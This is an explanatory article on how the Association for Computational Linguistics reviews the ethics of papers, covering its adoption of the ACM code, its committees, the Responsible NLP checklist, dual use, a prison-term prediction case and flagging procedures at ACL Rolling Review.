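# Ethics Review at the Association for Computational Linguistics: The Code, the Committee and the Reviewing of Papers

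## The code of ethics and the bodies that apply it

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the international scientific and professional society for people who work on language and computation, a field better known as natural language processing (NLP). Its main meeting, held each summer, is also called ACL. Its three regional chapters, EACL for Europe, NAACL for North America and AACL for the Asia-Pacific region, hold conferences under their own names. The other large ACL conference is EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). NLP researchers publish their main results at these conferences more than in journals, so the people who select conference papers largely decide what the field publishes.

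Authors used to submit to each conference separately. In November 2020 the ACL's executive committee backed a pilot of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared service that reviews papers in regular cycles before authors commit them to a conference. The major conferences later moved their submissions to it.

Ethics review is an extra step in this process. A reviewer who suspects an ethical problem can flag the paper, and a separate ethics reviewer may then assess only that problem against the ACL Code of Ethics. The ACL adapted this code from the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a much larger society of computing professionals, by rewording one section.

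### From a blog post to a resolution

Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit presented an opinion paper on the social impact of NLP at the ACL meeting in summer 2016, and a group of researchers then discussed whether the field needed a code of ethics. That December a blog post, *Should the NLP and ML Communities have a Code of Ethics?* (2016), argued publicly for one. Its author pointed out that neither the ACL nor the foundations behind two large machine-learning conferences had a code of ethics, while the ACM, the British Computer Society and the Linguistic Society of America had codes of ethics or conduct. The post included a draft assembled from existing codes, whose last rule was that members should treat violations as inconsistent with membership. The ACL's leadership did not take up the idea at first. A commenter who had raised it at a board meeting wrote that "no one seemed interested", so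 the commenter had organised a workshop instead.

That workshop met at EACL in 2017, and a second followed at NAACL in 2018. Ethics then became a regular track at ACL conferences, according to *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process* (Bender, 2024). Emily Bender, a linguist who co-chaired ethics review at NAACL 2021, also explains why university ethics boards left a gap. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) approves research on human participants, but the people a language system affects often do not meet the definition of a human subject. Some of the research takes place outside federally funded universities, and researchers inside them often skip the board. One of Bender's case studies, a 2019 paper on predicting prison terms, used published court records.

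On 5 March 2020 the ACL's executive committee resolved to adopt the ACM Code, with new wording for section 4.2. Members were to give the code a "contextually appropriate interpretation", reading "ACL member" in place of "ACM member".

### What the code requires

The ACM's council approved the text on 22 June 2018, after a two-year revision of the 1992 code. The booklet from the ACM (2018) sets out 25 principles in four sections: seven general ethical principles, nine professional responsibilities, seven principles for people in leadership and two on compliance. Each principle has an explanatory guideline, and the preamble makes the public good the paramount consideration. Several principles may apply to one case and conflict, so two careful reviewers can disagree about the same paper. Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired the committee behind the revision, said in the announcement by the ACM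 (2018) that the code was a basis for decisions and had "not been designed as an algorithm".

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* match common faults in papers with particular principles of the code. The broadest of these principles are 1.1 and 1.2. Under 1.1, computing professionals should contribute to society and human well-being, and should give priority to the less advantaged when the interests of groups conflict. Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm", where harm means negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. People who cause harm by accident must undo or mitigate it as far as they can, and people who intentionally build harm into a system must ensure that it is ethically justified. Principle 2.5 requires computing professionals to evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict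 a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. A paper that proposes a system without considering who might suffer from it can fall short on all three principles.

Principle 1.4, on fairness, prohibits prejudicial discrimination. A failure to design for inclusiveness and accessibility may also count as unfair discrimination, even if the designers intended none. ARR applies the principle to authors who overlook bias in their data or in a model's output.

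Two further principles concern data. Under 1.6, professionals should collect only the minimum of personal information, take precautions against re-identifying anonymised people, and obtain consent before reusing information for a new purpose. Under 2.8, they should not access other people's systems or data unless they reasonably believe that the owner would authorise it, or have a compelling belief that access serves the public good. Under the guideline to 2.8, public accessibility is not enough on its own to imply authorisation, which matters for a field that collects much of its text from the web.

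One of the fictional cases in the ACM's booklet is close to NLP practice. A researcher named Quinn builds a tool that links anonymised genetic tests, anonymised clinical diagnoses and public social media posts. The ethics board approves the study because all the data are anonymous or public and all users opted in. Quinn then finds a bug that wrongly merges some people's records, and proposes to release the source code so that others can check it. Relying mainly on principles 1.2 and 1.6, the ACM argues that releasing the code creates unpredictable risks of re-identification even if the data stay private, and that people who opted in could not have foreseen this use. Despite the earlier approval, Quinn's team should return to the board before releasing the code.

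Principle 3.3 applies less directly to papers. The ACM wrote it for leaders, who should manage staff and resources to enhance the quality of working life, but ARR applies it to the treatment of annotators, the people who label data for researchers. The ACL's resolution invites this kind of adaptation. ARR also tells ethics reviewers to state each problem in terms of the code and not to rely on national law, because the authors may work in another country.

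### What section 4.2 commits members to

The reworded section opens with the instruction to "treat violations of the Code as inconsistent with membership in the ACL". Members should encourage everyone in the field, including non-members, to follow the code. A member who recognises a breach "should consider reporting" it, which "may result in remedial action".

Members have a duty only to consider reporting a violation, and the ACL promises no particular response. Despite its strong opening, the section does not make expulsion automatic. In the ACM's original, remedial action follows a separate enforcement policy, under which the ACM accepts complaints on a set form and expects complainants to identify the provisions at issue. The ACL's version drops the reference to that policy without replacing it, so the section has no procedure for handling reports.

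Section 4.2 does not mention papers either. The conferences, which can set conditions for anyone who submits or attends, had to link the code to publication. Under ACL's *Code of Conduct* for the 2026 meeting, for example, registering means agreeing to follow the code.

### EMNLP 2020 and the questions it raised

EMNLP 2020 was the first conference to cite the code in its call for papers, although reviewers for ACL 2020 had already been asked to evaluate the ethical implications of submissions, as ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) record. According to Confident Conference's *EMNLP 2020* (2020), the organisers added an ethics policy on 10 March, five days after the executive's resolution. EMNLP's *Call for Papers* (2020) required authors to honour the ACM Code and to discuss in their paper any ethical issues it might raise. The organisers reserved the right to reject papers whose authors had violated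 the code or had inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns.

The organisers called in an ethics committee to apply this policy only after the reviewing process. Karën Fort and Dirk Hovy chaired it, with six further members. According to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, they examined 15 papers. Eight were accepted on condition that specified changes were made, and six were rejected on ethical grounds. The conference had 3,359 submissions, and probably only papers that had already alarmed somebody reached the committee, so the figures do not measure how common ethical problems were. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the organisers wrote of "difficult decisions" for the main conference and at least one workshop, and regretted that such work would remain an important part of reviewing. The chairs of NAACL 2021 started earlier, with 39 committee members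 and published guidance.

On 11 November 2020, days before EMNLP opened, the executive committee discussed what the code meant in practice. ACL's *2020Q4 Exec Meeting Minutes* (2020) largely record questions about whether the code could apply only to individuals and their research or the society might one day act against a company, whether the executive should check a sponsor against the code before accepting its money, and what would happen if the ACL's president worked for the organisation at fault. They record no answers. In August 2021 the executive approved a conflict-of-interest policy for sponsorship, but none of its published resolutions since then extends the code to organisations.

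The discussion of papers went further but reached no decision. Members noted that the ACL had no instructions for applying the code consistently across conferences, and thought it should enforce a uniform standard. They used data from companies such as Facebook and Twitter as their example. Hinrich Schütze, then president, held that the ACL should reject a paper if its authors had broken the agreement under which they obtained their data. Rada Mihalcea replied that people might disagree on whether authors had done so, and asked who should decide. Others proposed an ethics officer on the executive, a general principle in the call for papers, or a check by ordinary reviewers.

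### The ACL Ethics Committee

The executive decided to address the problem of consistency with a standing committee. Early in 2021 it asked Mihalcea and a colleague to coordinate the plan. ACL's *2021Q1 Minutes (public version)* (2021) list questions for the committee to settle, including how to report an ethics case and what would happen after a report. The executive approved a founding statement on 15 April 2021 and the chairs and members on 29 September. Mihalcea announced the committee publicly in October in *ACL Establishes Its Ethics Committee*.

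In its founding statement for the committee, the ACL gives it four tasks: to define guidelines and processes for ethical concerns, to coordinate with the ethics chairs of the conferences, to explain to members how to report a concern, and to compile educational resources on the limits and social effects of language technology. The statement provides for three co-chairs with five-year terms and six members with three-year terms, with one co-chair and two members from each of the three chapters' regions. The first co-chairs were Fort for Europe, Min-Yen Kan for Asia and Yulia Tsvetkov for the Americas.

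The committee soon narrowed its own role. It found that the executive had given it no specific scope, and in ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) it declined to become "an operational arm for ethics review". It would not keep a pool of reviewers or handle individual cases. Instead it surveyed ACL members and wrote guidelines for authors, reviewers and organisers, which it described as suggestions, not mandates. Although the committee grew out of a wish for a uniform standard, it can only recommend guidelines to ARR, whose leadership is autonomous.

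Kan is the only one of the committee's nine founding members still serving, with a term that runs to the end of 2026. Tsvetkov and Luciana Benotti swapped the roles of co-chair and member in June 2024. Because of a gap in recruiting, the co-chairs ran the committee alone for the last two months of that year. ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026) name Zhijing Jin and Aurélie Névéol as new chairs from 2025. In August 2026 the committee's page listed Névéol, Jin and Kan as co-chairs, with six members and four student members, though the ACL's general page of officers still listed Benotti instead of Jin. The committee meets monthly and shifts the time of each meeting by eight hours, so that no time zone always gets the least convenient hour.

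### Who handles what

Several other bodies have "ethics" or "conduct" in their names, so a reader with a concern can easily write to the wrong one. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) distinguishes the three standing committees, and ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* describes the two kinds of ethics chairs.

| Body | What it handles | What it can do |
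|---|---|---|
| ACL Ethics Committee | General guidance on research ethics | Advise conferences, ARR and members |
| ARR ethics chairs | Papers that reviewers flag during an ARR cycle | Decide which need a full ethics review, and supervise it |
| Conference ethics chairs | Flagged papers at one conference | Organise ethics reviews and make recommendations to the program chairs |
| Professional Conduct Committee | Complaints of harassment | Handle complaints and recommend action to the executive |
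| Publication Ethics Committee | Misconduct in writing, reviewing or publishing papers | Investigate and recommend sanctions |

Ethics chairs change with each conference. The chairs for ACL 2026 were Margaret Mitchell and Paco Guzman. Mitchell had raised the idea of a code at the society's business meeting ten years earlier. Under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, conference chairs must agree on a shared policy with their ARR counterparts, since both deal with the same papers.

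The ACL created the Publication Ethics Committee to fill a gap left by the Professional Conduct Committee, which it had set up to handle complaints under its anti-harassment policy. In July 2019 the Professional Conduct Committee suggested a parallel policy on academic misconduct, according to ACL's *2019Q3 Minutes (public version)* (2019). In early 2021 it asked the executive to give the task to somebody else. The executive established the new committee on 3 February 2024 and approved its policy on 13 June and its procedures on 19 November. The new committee's remit includes plagiarism, changes to the author list without the co-authors' agreement, undisclosed use of generative AI and manipulation of peer review.

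Unlike the Ethics Committee, it handles individual cases. At least three of its members examine the evidence, and the accused can respond to both the complaint and the provisional decision. Sanctions range from a required revision to removal of the paper or a one- to five-year ban on submissions, and they generally require a vote of the executive. In May 2025 the executive approved sanctions in three cases, and a month later it rejected an appeal in another.

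The code covers the subjects handled by all these bodies, including harassment (principle 1.4) and dishonesty (principle 1.3), but the division of work among them does not follow it. ARR's guidelines allow ethics reviewers to raise plagiarism and falsified results, although the Publication Ethics Committee also handles plagiarism. The 2026 code of conduct directs reports of any breach of the code of ethics to the Professional Conduct Committee or the executive, although Cahill and colleagues describe that committee as a body for harassment complaints. Neither committee's procedure is well suited to the case of a member who builds a harmful system for an employer and never submits a paper about it. For such a case, section 4.2 still provides only for a possible report and a possible, unspecified remedy.

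## What authors are asked to address, including dual use

The code contains no instructions for writing a paper, so conferences and ARR have written their own questions for authors. The questions began as advice from one conference and are now a form that authors must complete for every submission to ARR.

### The questions of 2021

As ethics chairs of NAACL 2021, Bender and Fort posted an FAQ for authors a month before the submission deadline. They explain in the *NAACL Ethics Review Process Report-Back* that their first aim was to teach and that they did not expect to prevent every harm or catch every fault. The organisers of ACL-IJCNLP 2021, held that summer, reused most of the text. Their version, the *Ethics FAQ*, has separate advice for four kinds of paper.

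Authors who present a new dataset should respect the terms of use of their sources and the privacy and property rights of the people who wrote the texts. Earlier use does not necessarily make a dataset acceptable. Authors should explain how they paid annotators and why the pay was fair, and should mention any IRB approval. They should describe the data in enough detail for readers to judge which groups of speakers the technology is likely to work for. Bender and Fort considered the question of pay "fairly settled" but found no agreed practice for text collected from websites. Their recommendations distinguished between reusing a scraped dataset without redistributing it and scraping a new one to distribute.

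If a paper uses characteristics such as gender or race, its authors should avoid guessing them, for instance from people's names. They should also avoid suggesting that people write in a certain way because of their demographic group. If people have not reported these characteristics themselves, authors may need to change the research question, or at least state where the labels came from.

For experiments that need a lot of computing power, authors should estimate the energy used, including in preliminary runs. If no better figure exists, they can give the running time and type of hardware. Bender and Fort add that the estimate matters even if the authors used only clean energy, because people who adopt the method later may not have access to it.

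The advice on applications covers systems as different as sentiment analysis, essay scoring and software that flags medical records. Authors should check that the task they have automated matches the way people would really use the system, and then consider:

- who benefits if the technology works as intended, and who might suffer
- how it can fail, and whom a failure might harm
- which biases in the data or the model could contribute to such failures
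- how people could misuse it, and what could prevent that
- what further risks arise if the deployed system learns from its users
- whether any of these harms would fall mainly on marginalised or otherwise vulnerable people

NAACL and ACL allowed extra space for an ethical considerations section. ACL 2021 advised authors who were unsure whether they needed one to include it, even if it was only a few sentences long. The section was optional, but the organisers warned that they would probably reject a paper that raised ethical issues and did not discuss them. NAACL 2021's ethics chairs wrote that if researchers had violated people's privacy in collecting their data, nothing in an ethics section could remedy it.

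### From a voluntary checklist to a required one

The first round of ethics review at NAACL 2021 exposed many disagreements about data. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021) proposed a checklist that authors would complete voluntarily and publish as an appendix. Authors who reused a dataset would explain why they chose it and whether their use fitted its original purpose and licence. Authors who created a dataset would state their legal basis for using the texts, describe how they collected them, discuss possible harms, and set conditions for safe reuse.

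One of these checklist conditions required the licence for any released data or model to be compatible with the terms on which the researchers got access to the data. This was meant to close a loophole in European data protection law, which allows some research on personal data that a company could not carry out. If researchers then release the data, or a model trained on it, under a licence that permits commercial use, companies gain what the law would have denied them.

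Some researchers thought all this unnecessary because university boards already reviewed such work. Rogers and colleagues replied that US boards are discouraged from considering the long-term impact of research, and cited a count in which fewer than 0.8% of NLP studies since 2006 had sought a board's approval. They added that national rules differ, so without its own minimum standard the ACL would have no basis for refusing a paper from an institution that disregarded privacy. Finally, they argued that a board approves a plan before the work starts, but people who want to reuse a dataset need to see the reasoning after publication.

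The program chairs of NAACL 2022 combined this proposal with a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and one on reproducibility by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. They explained in NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that earlier chairs had asked for clearer and more consistent flags, and for ethics to enter the process sooner. Until then, ARR had only encouraged authors to use separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. It made the combined Responsible NLP checklist compulsory from the December 2021 deadline, a change announced in ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021).

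The current version, which ACL Rolling Review last updated for its October 2024 cycle, has 18 questions in five parts:

- Part A, for every paper, covers limitations and potential risks.
- Part B covers data, code and models: credit, licences, intended use, personal or offensive content, and documentation.
- Part C covers computational experiments, including the size of the models and the computing budget.
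- Part D covers annotators and other human participants: their instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and demographics, and approval by an ethics board.
- Part E covers the use of AI assistants in research, coding or writing.

Authors who answer "Yes" to a checklist question name the section of the paper that holds the information, and those who answer "No" explain why. ARR accepts simple reasons, such as being unable to find a dataset's licence, and a "No" is not in itself grounds for rejection. The checklist mostly requires disclosure and does not define fair pay or adequate consent. Authors must still discuss the effects of their work on society even if an ethics board has approved it.

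*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets stricter rules on two of these topics. Researchers breach the policy if they study human subjects without oversight from an available ethics board, so a well-argued "No" in the checklist may not protect them. If no board exists, they must justify the safeguards they used. Authors may print harmful text, such as hate speech, only if it is relevant to the technical content and helps to explain it, and they must put a warning before it.

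The formal requirements of an ARR submission now differ from part to part, and authors can easily confuse them:

| Part of the submission | Status | If it is missing or deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations section | Optional, outside the page limit | No penalty for the missing section, but possible rejection if the paper inadequately addresses legitimate ethical concerns |
| Limitations section | Required since the December 2023 cycle, outside the page limit | Rejection without review |
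| Responsible NLP checklist | Required since December 2021 | Possible rejection without review if it is incorrect, incomplete or misleading |

*ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) confirms that a missing ethics section does not by itself justify an ethics review. Authors who leave it out must still answer question A2 of the checklist, either by pointing to where the paper discusses risks or by explaining why it doesn't. ARR also advises authors to read the checklist at the start of a project, because they cannot get some things, such as a board's approval, after the work is done.

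Starting with EMNLP 2025, conferences publish the completed Responsible NLP checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ARR hoped that authors would think harder about their answers if everyone could read them.

### Two meanings of dual use

Dual use usually means that people can take a system built for one purpose and use it for another, typically harmful, one. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI described in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would adapt it to generate propaganda, so it first released only a small version, then released the larger ones in stages over nine months while it studied the risks with other organisations. It found minimal evidence of misuse. Leins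 and colleagues commend the effort but point out that it was voluntary and that not every institution has the resources for it.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) gives "dual use" a wider meaning. In ACL 2021's *Ethics Review Questions*, reviewers had separate questions on whether a paper addressed harm from a technology that works correctly and is used as intended, harm from one that gives incorrect results, and harm from misuse. None of these questions used the term "dual use". Question A2 of the current checklist covers almost the same three cases, but ARR calls them all dual use. In its guidelines for ethics reviewers, ARR likewise refers to "intended or potential applications of the research (i.e., dual use)". It ties these applications to principles 1.1, 1.2 and 2.5 of the code, and expects authors to discuss how to mitigate the harms and risks they find.

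A sample review in the same guidelines shows why the wider meaning matters. The imagined paper presents a system that would reveal which people are LGBTQIA. Its correct predictions would expose people who may have told nobody, and its errors would label others falsely. Both harms occur when the system is used as intended. The reviewer sees no way to avoid them and suggests that the authors promise not to release their model, data and code.

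An author who took "dual use" in its usual sense might discuss only what a hostile government could do with such a system, and think that this answered the question. The author might also choose the wrong remedy. ARR suggests measures such as gated release, which gives access only to approved users, and monitoring for misuse. These can keep a system from the wrong people, but do little if approved users cause the harm by using it as designed. The safest way to answer question A2 is therefore to treat intended use, error and misuse separately.

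A frequent objection to such questions is that people can misuse anything, even a neutral tool such as a parser, which analyses the grammar of sentences. Rogers and colleagues accept this but argue that tools still differ in the ease, likelihood and probable consequences of misuse. ARR expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but encourages authors to discuss risks if they can see a path to an application.

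### A case: predicting prison terms

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, EMNLP 2019) presented a model that predicts how long a court will imprison a defendant. The researchers built a dataset of 238,749 criminal cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court. The model reads the prosecutors' accusation and predicts a term of up to 240 months for each charge, and a simple formula combines these into a total. The model did better than every other model they tested. Its total matched the court's exactly in 8.6% of the test cases and came within 20% of it in 40.4%.

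Chen and colleagues included a separate section on the ethics of their work, although EMNLP did not yet have an ethics policy. Leins and colleagues later chose the paper as a test case, stressing that they did not want to shame its authors. Most of their criticisms correspond to questions that conferences began to ask in 2021.

The intended use is the most contentious point. Chen and colleagues hoped to make criminal justice more efficient and fairer. They recommended using the model as "one anonymous checker" in the review phase, when other judges check a presiding judge's decision. Leins and colleagues were more concerned about this primary use than about dual use or misuse. They asked how much weight judges should give to the system, and said that courts arguably should not use algorithms at all for decisions about human freedom.

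The accuracy figures support their doubt, even for the modest role that Chen and colleagues proposed. A checker that raised an alarm whenever its prediction differed from the judge's sentence by more than 20% would have done so in about 60% of the test cases. Judges would soon ignore it, or feel pressure to change sentences that nobody had shown to be wrong.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that an error by their model could put people in prison for years or release a dangerous criminal. In the 100 examples they examined, the prosecutors' accusations often left out facts that affect a sentence, such as a recent previous offence. The model also handled rare circumstances badly, such as when a defendant had injured somebody through excessive self-defence.

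They warned that a model might learn past discrimination by race or class, but did not measure this bias. The dataset does not explicitly record the defendants' demographics. Leins and colleagues also found no details about the court officials whose sentences the model learns to reproduce, although studies in other countries have found demographic bias in legal decisions.

The obvious misuse would be to let the model set sentences instead of checking them. Chen and colleagues foresaw this and warned against judges relying too heavily on the system. A paper that addressed only misuse would have looked fairly responsible.

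The data raise other problems, which Leins and colleagues say the paper overlooks entirely. The paper mentions no ethics review or contact with the defendants. The records were public, but the only privacy measure was to remove first names. A reader might still identify a defendant from a surname and a place, especially if the defendant belonged to an ethnic minority or lived in a thinly populated area. Some records may also contain personal details about victims. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still imply that the person was guilty. Other researchers had already used similar court records at major conferences, but Leins and colleagues did not treat this as a waiver, and ACL 2021's organisers took the same position in their FAQ.

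Better documentation would have solved part of this. Leins and colleagues recommend a data statement, a structured description of whose language a dataset contains and how its makers chose it, and they think involving legal authorities would have helped. Neither measure can settle whether courts should use such predictions, which depends more on the purpose than the technique. Leins and colleagues, for instance, looked more favourably on a 2016 study that used court proceedings to predict human rights violations, though they wanted better documentation there too. ARR defines dual use broadly, so an ethics reviewer could now question the purpose of the prison-term model under principles 1.1 and 1.2, even though that purpose would not be a dual-use issue in the usual sense of the term.

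### What researchers thought about misuse in 2022

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work in NLP how they dealt with dual use. Their anonymous online survey ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it. Most of the 48 worked in universities, and only four were based in Asia or Africa.

Of the 48 respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse of their own work, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common measure, at 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support. The percentages are rough because so few people responded. Kaffee and colleagues also suspect that people interested in the topic of misuse were more likely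 to finish the survey. If so, the share who took no steps may have been higher in the field as a whole. The survey is also too old to describe how researchers behave now.

Kaffee and colleagues first gave participants a short definition of dual use, which 56% agreed with but many found vague. The revised definition is the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. It excludes unintended harm, such as gender bias in machine translation, and work whose primary use is harmful, such as predicting reoffending, an example for which they refer to Leins and colleagues. ARR counts both unintended harm and harmful primary uses as dual use.

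They also proposed eight questions for conferences to add to their checklists. The first is whether authors have stated the intended use of what they created. The next four are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether authors drew on available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to prevent it, and whether its ethics board reviewed and approved the work for dual use. As worded, the questions about surveillance and oppression would also cover a system built for those purposes, although the definition of dual use is narrower.

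ARR has not adopted the eight questions as a set. Its checklist has one question on intended use and mentions surveillance and disinformation as examples of risk, but it has nothing specific on military applications or on training.

### Reporting flaws in deployed systems

Security research is also dual use, because a paper that describes a weakness in a widely used model helps the developers repair it but also informs anyone who wants to exploit it. On 25 April 2025 the ACL's executive committee added a rule on co-ordinated disclosure to the publication ethics policy, which made obligatory what had previously been a matter for discussion.

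The rule applies to authors who use a specific, previously unpublished adversarial technique to make a model or other technology behave harmfully. They must try to contact its developers at least 30 days before first publishing the weakness anywhere. A preprint counts as publication, so authors who post their paper online the day they submit it must have notified the developers at least 30 days earlier. Authors who post later can let the 30 days run during review.

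Cahill and colleagues also require authors to document the process, recording at least whom they contacted, how and on which dates, and when they received any reply. A paper that reports a new weakness but has no such record may breach the policy. The developers have no veto. Authors must attempt contact and allow a reasonable time, but they need not get an answer or wait for the developers to fix the problem.

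The rule does not cover a model that behaves badly in ordinary use, because that involves no adversarial technique. A study that finds biased or false answers to normal questions needs no advance notice, even if the model has millions of users. The rule also does not cover techniques that are already public, or papers published before it took effect.

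## How a paper is flagged, reviewed and decided on

ACL conferences worked out the main steps of ethics review in 2021, before ARR took over most of the reviewing. The process is easiest to follow from flag to decision at NAACL 2021, because the ethics chairs and the program chairs each published an account.

### The papers of NAACL 2021

The NAACL 2021 review form had a yes-or-no question on whether the paper should go to the ethics committee. Reviewers had to answer it independently of their opinion of the paper's quality and, if they chose "Yes", explain their concerns. They flagged 143 of 1,797 submissions to the main track (8%), 9 of 128 to the industry track (7%) and 4 of 42 to the system demonstrations track (9.5%).

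Bender and Fort, the ethics chairs, write in their report on NAACL 2021 that they made a first pass through these 156 papers. Most of the doubtful flags had no written reason, so they asked the reviewers to supply one or withdraw the flag. In a few other cases, they judged that the paper needed no ethics review. That left 113 papers.

Two ethics reviewers read each paper, so committee members wrote about six reviews each. No member reviewed a paper by authors from the country where that member worked, because Bender and Fort wanted to protect the committee from repercussions. ACL now recommends the same precaution to all its conferences, since ethics reviewers may come under pressure from their institutions or governments.

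The ethics reviewers answered three questions:

- Does the research raise ethical concerns, either in the way the researchers carried it out or in the potential impact of the technology?
- Does the way the authors describe the research raise any, for example by treating identity categories as essential properties of people?
- What should the authors improve, for this conference or in future work?

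The authors could read the ethics reviewers' answers. Each reviewer also used a confidential field to recommend accepting the paper as it was, accepting it on conditions, or rejecting it on ethical grounds. A reviewer who wanted conditions had to make them clear in the part the authors would see.

The ordinary reviews had already come in by then, but the chairs chose not to limit ethics review to papers with high scores. Their main aim was to teach, and authors whose paper was rejected for other reasons could still use the advice in their next version. The committee was also large enough to review everything.

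Bender and Fort had less time to make their own recommendations to the track chairs, so they made them only for the 30 papers that nobody had yet marked "reject" or "maybe reject". They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting 4 on ethical grounds.

*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, by the program chairs (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), gives smaller numbers, with 13 recommendations for conditional acceptance and 4 for rejection. The other two conditional cases were probably in the industry and demonstration tracks, which had their own chairs. The program chairs conditionally accepted only seven papers. They later rejected one of these, and the other six appeared at the conference.

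These figures are compatible because the ethics chairs made recommendations and the program chairs made the decisions. The ethics chairs judged only a paper's ethics, while the program chairs also considered its scientific quality and rejected some of the same papers on technical grounds. ACL's table of past conferences lists 15 papers from NAACL 2021 under "Conditional accept" and 4 under "Reject on ethical grounds", but these are the ethics chairs' recommendations, not the final decisions.

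NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that, for most of the seven papers, the authors had to clarify how they had treated human participants, what their IRB protocols were, and whether their data collection complied with the relevant websites' terms of service. In a sample letter, the program chairs set a different kind of condition, a fuller discussion of how the technology could fail, whom a failure might harm, whether marginalised groups would suffer more failures, and which malicious uses regulators should know about.

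Authors can meet such conditions by rewriting, but Hakkani-Tur and colleagues found that some papers would have needed different research. The program chairs checked the revisions for the main track, and Bender and Fort checked those for the other two tracks. Authors could ask for feedback on a draft before the final-version deadline. After that date the organisers accepted no more changes and dropped any paper that had not met its conditions.

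### Who can flag a paper at ARR, and when

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) now handles the first part of this process for all conferences that use it. According to its *Peer review process participants*, reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs can all flag a paper. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs within one topic.

Most flags come from two checklists completed before reviewing begins. The area chair's checklist has a question on whether the paper needs an in-depth ethics review. In the October 2024 cycle, area chairs had to complete it by 28 October, three weeks before the reviews were due. Reviewers complete a similar checklist after they receive their papers, and they can also flag a paper while writing the review.

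ARR accepts flags at any time. But if an area chair first raises an issue in the meta-review (the summary judgement at the end of the cycle), it is generally too late for an ethics review in that cycle, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*. Area chairs should still report a serious problem that everyone else has missed. The ACL Ethics Committee advises organisers to set a clear deadline for flags and to reserve two to three weeks for the ethics reviews themselves.

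The ACL Rolling Review (ARR) review form has two fields for ethics. Under "Ethical Concerns", reviewers describe any problems and how far the authors have acknowledged or addressed them. Under "Needs Ethics Review", they say whether the paper should have an in-depth ethics review and why. ARR reserves in-depth reviews for "very challenging papers", so a reviewer can criticise a paper's ethics in the first field without flagging it in the second. In October 2026 ARR introduced a new form for the authors' Responsible NLP checklist, but its *ARR Changelog* lists no change that year to how reviewers flag papers.

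Reviewers do not need to be experts in ethics to flag a paper. ACL Rolling Review asks them to look for problems with datasets and how researchers collected them, for potential abuse, and for disadvantages to minority groups. A flag is not grounds for rejecting a paper without review.

### Flags that do not lead to a review

A reviewer who flags a paper must give a reason, because the ethics chairs use it to decide whether the paper needs a full review and who should write that review. In February 2024, ARR's ethics chairs, Alikhani and Prabhakaran, reported that "a huge majority" of papers reached them with the reason left blank or filled in with something like "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". Some of these flags were probably accidental, since reviewers sometimes withdraw a flag they set by mistake.

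Other reviewers gave a reason that did not call for an ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran listed the common mistakes and, for most of them, what would make a flag appropriate:

| Not enough on its own | What could justify a flag |
|---|---|
| No written reason | A short, clear account of the concern |
| A missing ethics or limitations section, or a badly completed checklist | A specific ethical issue in the research |
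| A problem with copyright, consent or transparency that the reviewer has already identified | An aspect that needs a deeper look |
| The use of data | Possible misuse or unethical handling of the data |
| The use of human annotators | A specific concern, such as exploitation |
| A dataset on a sensitive topic, such as misinformation | Work with marginalised communities, or material that could traumatise annotators |
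| A high-stakes field, such as medicine, education or law | Signs that the authors neglected regulations or necessary precautions |
| A paper about the ethics of NLP | Sensitive content in that particular paper |

The advice on consent and copyright is the hardest to apply. Alikhani and Prabhakaran want reviewers who find a consent or copyright problem to raise it with the authors in the ordinary review, since the problem has already been identified. But ACL Rolling Review, in its reviewer guidelines, assigns questions about ethics approval and annotators' pay to ethics reviewers. A reviewer can reasonably follow both documents by describing the problem in the review and flagging the paper only if judging the problem takes expertise the reviewer lacks.

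### Triage and assignment

Every flag triggers an email to all of ARR's ethics chairs. The chairs copy the flagged papers into a shared spreadsheet, remove duplicates (several reviewers may flag the same paper), and assign each paper to one chair. That chair reads the stated reason for the flag and, if in doubt, the abstract or more of the paper. ACL set a 48-hour target for this step in its handbook for the ethics chairs of its 2025 meeting.

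If a paper needs no full review, the chair may leave a short note. ACL suggests doing so when it would help the authors or the person who raised the flag to know that somebody had looked. A flag with the reason "None" needs no answer, but a reviewer who flagged a missing ethics section might do it again unless somebody explains that this is not enough reason to flag a paper.

The chair chooses an ethics reviewer for each remaining paper, from outside the authors' country if possible, and sends reminders as the deadline approaches. ACL's general recommendations call for one ethics review per paper, while the 2025 handbook calls for two reviewers where possible. At the 2024 meeting, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), one ethics reviewer and one ethics chair assessed each paper.

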